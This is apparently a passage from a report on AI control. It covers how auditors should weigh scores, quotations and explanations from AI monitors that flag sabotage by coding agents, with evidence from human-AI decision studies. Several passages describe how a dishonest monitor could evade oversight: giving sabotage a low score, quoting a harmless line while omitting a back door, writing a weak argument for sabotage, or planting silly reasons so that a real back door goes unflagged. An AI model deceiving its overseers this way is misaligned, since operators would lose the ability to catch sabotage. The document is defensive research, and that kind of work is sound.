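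Because most of the sabotage is near the top of the list, most of these thresholds are fairly low, and saving time adds few catches. If a format cut audits to 20 minutes, auditors could open 120 actions, but the extra 20 would yield only 0.07 catches a day at the rate assumed earlier for actions ranked just below the list. The thresholds also don't account for false accusations, which could make a format a bad choice even if it led to more catches.

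### Scores and evidence pointers

A score alone takes almost no time to read, but it doesn't show the auditor where to look. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites several surveys which argue that security teams shouldn't rank alerts by severity alone, and that they also need to know how important the affected system is and how its users normally behave. An ordinary program could add similar facts to a suspicion score, such as whether the login page protects customers' accounts, without an explanation from the monitor.

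An untrusted monitor that reports only a score can't use a written explanation to persuade an auditor to dismiss a finding. It can still hide sabotage by giving it a low score.

Pointers are the lowest-effort way to tell the auditor where to look, and quotations were the only form of help that clearly improved accuracy in Google DeepMind's first fact-checking experiment. Evidence from medicine is less encouraging, although the physicians studied were shown a diagnosis along with the supporting material. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 69 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays. For some X-rays, they saw an AI diagnosis and four other X-rays that doctors had confirmed as examples of it. When the AI was right, physicians were right 69% of the time with the comparison images, 64% with the diagnosis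 alone and 45% with no AI. The gap between 69% and 64% could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, physicians were right 27% of the time with or without the comparison images.

Marking the evidence can make reviewers less accurate. *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* reports that optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with an AI diagnosis, and 68% when the AI also marked regions of the image. The outputs were ambiguous by design, so this is close to a worst case, but many flags in an audit queue will be ambiguous too.

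Pointers may not save time either. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists for four months and found that AI shortened their reading of normal chest X-rays but not of abnormal ones. Reading times rose with the software's abnormality score. Every action in the operator's queue has a high score, so auditors would probably save little time by dismissing obviously normal cases.

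An untrusted monitor could still quote line 30 and leave out line 212. To guard against this, the operator could have a trusted model choose a second set of pointers, or ask auditors to skim all forty changed lines before looking at any pointers. The operator should also check whether asking for quotations changes the scores. For this kind of test, *AutoMonitor-Bench (2026)* includes a prompt that requires the monitor to quote concrete evidence of misbehaviour as well as give a verdict.

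### Judging before seeing advice

Asking an auditor for a verdict before she reads the explanation is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think for themselves instead of accepting advice automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these immediately. Others had to either decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

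| Picking the ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing function (average of three) | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it, since people with no AI still did much better on these questions. Accuracy over all questions was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), so people who had to think first must have done roughly five points worse when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing functions, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay or a button.

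Later tests with professionals show a similar trade-off. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own findings. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%. The second group agreed less whether the AI was right or wrong, and overall accuracy was almost the same (91% and 90%). Judging first therefore made the radiologists less inclined to agree but no better at telling correct flags from incorrect ones (in signal detection terms, d′ was about 2.4 for the first group and 2.3 for the second).

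If the operator's auditors agreed with flags six percentage points less often, whether the flags were correct or not, they would mistake about 5.6 fewer harmless actions a day for sabotage and catch 0.4 fewer sabotaged ones. Having auditors judge first can therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)* defines as rejecting correct AI advice.

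People may also ignore advice that comes late. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 findings after seeing the flags, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. But these flags gave a confidence figure but no argument. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors revised more readily after reading a language model's written comparison of their assessment with its own. The trial randomised 70 doctors to consult the model before or after making their own diagnosis. Among those who consulted it afterwards, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

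The order made no clear difference to the doctors' overall scores, which averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. But the model alone did at least as well as the doctors who used it, so relying on it did them little harm. An audit queue differs because 94 of the 100 flags are false alarms, and the case for judging before seeing the advice is stronger when the advice is often wrong.

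In the trial, Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis leaned towards that answer anyway. The operator should therefore have the monitor write its explanation before the auditor gives her verdict, and should not show the monitor that verdict.

Estimates of how much time judging first adds vary. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference, but with 19 people they could have missed a moderate one. Doctors in the diagnosis trial took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they didn't, a difference that could also be due to chance. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of lung scans. Consulting AI after a first reading made reports take 11% to 26%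 longer than with no AI, while having it available throughout made them 11% to 30% faster. In the two studies that compared the methods directly, radiologists found about two percentage points more of the nodules when they read first.

Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog (2026)* cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing functions may work relatively well for auditors, and Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate the extra effort better than consumers.

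Having auditors judge before they read the explanation is most clearly justified when the monitor is untrusted, because the operator can then see how often its explanations change an auditor's mind and in which direction. The operator could also set different rules for each direction. If an auditor had cleared the login edit, she could change her verdict to sabotage after reading about line 212, because she can check the line. If she had called the edit sabotage and the explanation persuaded her to clear it, a second auditor would have to agree without reading the explanation.

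### Explanations on request

If the monitor explains itself only on request, an auditor who knows the login system can ignore it, while one who has never seen the code can ask what line 212 does. Auditors spend time reading explanations only when they want help. The button in the meal experiment worked about as well as the other forcing functions, but the experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences.

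With this format, auditors may not know when they need help. An auditor who has read the forty lines and noticed nothing wrong has no reason to ask for an explanation. Auditors are most likely to ask when they are unsure, which is also when a misleading answer would influence them most. If the monitor is untrusted, a trusted model should answer the request, or the auditor should get only quotations.

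How easily auditors can check an answer matters in any format. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making (2022)* treats reliance as a trade-off between benefits and drawbacks, and forcing functions as a way to change the drawbacks. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations on people finding shortest routes through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. Full explanations may not have the same advantage in an audit, because a claim that line 212 is a deliberate back door is harder to check than a wrong route or a misspelled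 word.

### A second model, or a case for each side

The operator can also have a second model explain a flag. For example, after an untrusted monitor scores the login edit 87, a trusted model could read the edit and describe what each changed line does. This prevents the untrusted monitor from choosing the words, but the second model has no access to what caused the high score. It may also be too weak to understand the sabotage, and a confident explanation of the wrong line could be worse than none. If the second model is another copy of the agent, it adds little protection against collusion.

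Having a second model write the explanation doesn't guarantee better decisions, even when everyone is honest. *From Text to Trust (2025)* gave people a language model's analysis of another AI model's recommendations about incomes and repeat offending. The analysis did not significantly change people's accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. An explanation of code might help more, because the auditor can compare it with the code, whereas someone judging a prediction of reoffending has nothing to check it against.

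Withholding the AI's recommendation but still showing its explanation only partly solves the problem. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! (2023)* points out that the explanation still covers only the option the machine prefers. Giving arguments for and against would show the auditor both the back door and the old phone app. In the German experiment on reporting illegal posts, such arguments greatly reduced errors but took about 16% longer than a single suggestion, which is why the table assumes 35 minutes.

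Arguing both for and against sabotage takes extra time, so it is worthwhile mainly when acting on an accusation would be disruptive, for example if the operator would have to shut down an agent that many customers use. An untrusted monitor shouldn't write both arguments, because it could write a weak one for sabotage and a strong one for innocence. Two models could each argue one side, with a trusted model arguing for sabotage if necessary.

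### Storing explanations for investigations

Auditors don't read a stored explanation until something goes wrong, so it takes none of their time before then and can't sway their verdicts. The operator can therefore store one for every action, including low-scoring ones, even if the monitor is untrusted. The monitor has to write each explanation when it scores the action, because one written months later would be a guess.

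Stored explanations are also useful when read together. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* describes software that groups completed audit reports by attack strategy, type of failure and product, so that people can find recurring failures. Thirty notes dismissing concerns about a login token in edits by the same agent would justify an investigation, even though one such note means little.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

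OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every pull request in the company, and the reviewer has to decide which of its findings are worth a developer's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the rule behind it. A comment is worth showing if this quantity is positive:

chance it is correct × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

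The code reviewer prioritizes precision (the share of its comments that are correct) over recall (the share of real problems it reports), because developers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

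These figures show that developers find many of the comments useful, but a changed line doesn't prove that the fault was fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution (2026)* warns that, for review tools in general, closing a discussion doesn't mean the problem was fixed. It cites a company where people resolved 73.8% of automated comments. Developers can also reject good comments. In a talk with the same title as the article, Trębacz describes several comments on old code that seemed wrong until an hour's investigation showed they were right, so an auditor with 24 minutes would have dismissed them.

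The same rule applies when looking for sabotage, but the costs are very different. Suppose a correct comment on an ordinary bug saves $200, checking a comment costs $20, and a false alarm costs another $20. The comment is worth showing if it has at least an 18% chance of being correct. In the earlier example, a $40 audit of a sabotaged action prevented an expected $7,000 of harm. If a false alarm costs another $20, a flag is worth showing once the chance of sabotage reaches 0.9%. So if line 212 is likely to be there for an old phone app, a helpful reviewer should probably not mention it, but a monitor looking for sabotage should.

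Trębacz and colleagues recognise that different uses need different reviewers. When they train models to write code, they want automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept false alarms. Searching for sabotage is more like this than like reviewing code for developers, who can ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Auditors are paid to work through false alarms, although they may become less alert if nearly every flag is false.

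An operator with a fixed number of audits doesn't have to trade precision for recall when choosing which actions to audit. If the top 100 actions include six of the ten sabotaged ones, precision is 6% and recall is 60%, and moving a seventh into the top 100 would raise both. The trade-off does apply to how many suspicious lines the monitor mentions in each action.

The author's response is also a poor measure if the author might be a saboteur. An agent could fix a harmless fault that the reviewer mentions and leave a back door in place. OpenAI's reviewer and coding agent use the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. They compare how often the reviewer makes useful findings in code written by people and by Codex, and so far consider it similarly effective on both. This comparison could miss a rare back door that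 the reviewer never mentions.

One of their findings probably does carry over to monitors. A reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run code caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines. A monitor with the same access might find the old phone app and drop the accusation before an auditor had to read it.

### Reasons to explain that don't depend on catches

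Once an auditor decides that the login edit is sabotage, somebody may need to restore the old code, cancel tokens, check whether an intruder has already used one, and search the agent's other work for similar edits. A score of 87 doesn't help with any of this, but an explanation of what line 212 allows does. Auditors can read the explanation after the verdict, and only for actions they have called sabotage. If they call 23 actions a day sabotage, four of them correctly, reading each explanation for six minutes takes 2.3 of the team's 40 hours. Reading an explanation in every audit would take about eight hours.

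People affected by an accusation will also want reasons. The auditor should give her own, because she is responsible for the verdict and the monitor's reasons may not be faithful. Forensic psychiatrists, who write reports for courts, have long had to meet a similar standard. According to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, their guidelines require them to separate verified facts from unverified ones, disclose the limits of what they know and explain how the facts support their conclusions. An audit report in that form would record what line 212 does as a verified fact and the agent's intent as an inference.

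Explanations can also help the operator improve the monitor. Suppose a monitor flags 20 harmless edits in a month because each creates tokens with no expiry date. With scores alone, the operator knows only that the monitor was wrong 20 times. With explanations, the operator can see that the monitor's instructions don't mention the phone app, and adding one sentence about it could prevent more false alarms like these. In *Level Up!*, 32% of developers blamed incorrect AI review comments on missing knowledge about the project, and 25% fed corrections from human reviews back into the AI's instructions or context. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a product that uses feedback in a similar way, adjusting its model of the threats to users' code when they change a finding's severity rating.

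A dishonest monitor could exploit this by giving silly reasons for flagging token edits until the operator told it to ignore them. A real back door in one of those edits would then go unflagged. Before adopting a new instruction, the operator should check that the monitor still catches planted sabotage of the same kind.

### An experiment to settle the question

A decisive experiment would give professional auditors real agent work containing a few planted acts of sabotage, and vary only the monitor output shown with it, such as a numeric score or an explained flag.

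| Group | What auditors see with the login edit |
|---|---|
| Data only | The task and the changed code |
| Score | The same, plus 87 out of 100 |
| Evidence | The score and a quotation of line 212 |
| Argued reasons | The score and an argument that line 212 is a back door |
| Placebo | The score and an equally long, accurate text about the file's history |
| Misleading reasons | The score and a convincing argument about a harmless change on line 30 |

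Comparing argued reasons with evidence would show whether the argument adds anything to the quotation. The placebo group would show how much of any effect comes from just having more to read. The misleading group would measure the damage a dishonest monitor could do after ranking an action honestly, which had to be assumed in the earlier collusion calculation. The researchers would have to keep that group away from live work, because a misleading explanation could let real sabotage through.

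The main outcomes should be catches and false accusations per auditor hour, with catches as the primary measure. Auditors would work for fixed hours rather than through a fixed number of actions, so that the results reflect how long each format takes to use. Measuring accuracy alone could miss a useful result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight (2026)* tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and an agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. An operator with limited auditor hours would value the speed but worry that people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

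*DiscoveryAgent (2026)* offers a partial model for an experiment on sabotage. The study gave machine-learning experts an hour to find errors in an agent-written paper and its code, and let some of them use an AI audit agent. Reviewers had to locate and explain each error. A sabotage experiment needs the same rule. Otherwise, an auditor who flagged the login edit because of line 30 would wrongly get credit for a catch.

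Many studies of advice, including *More Isn't Always Better (2026)*, ask people for a verdict before and after they see the advice, to measure how much it changed their verdicts. But asking for a first verdict is itself a forcing function, because it makes people form their own view before seeing any advice. The experiment should therefore ask for a first verdict only in an extra group.

Sabotage would have to be rare in the experiment, since the two fraud studies suggest that people used to a low rate do badly when researchers raise it. Ndichu and colleagues report that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one security operations centre were linked to real attacks. They also recommend matching the length of a ranked list to what analysts can handle in a day and following the analysts over whole shifts. The experiment should run for weeks, because practice may remove the benefit of pointers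 and fatigue may increase reliance on arguments.

The main obstacle is the sample size. Each group would need to review about 850 sabotaged actions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recognition from 70% to the break-even 76%, with a 5% risk of a false positive. If 6% of the queue is sabotage, that means about 14,000 audits per group, or 34,000 hours for all six groups. Differences between auditors would increase these numbers. Detecting a rise to 85% would take much less time, about 4,700 hours in total.

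An operator could do part of this during ordinary work, as the Swedish screening trial did with radiologists. It could randomly assign half of its flags to be shown with a quotation and half with an argued explanation, and plant enough sabotage to make up 6% of the queue. At 100 audits a day, detecting a six-point difference between the two formats would take about 280 working days. The planted actions would displace six ordinary audits a day, but the operator would also learn how much sabotage its auditors miss.
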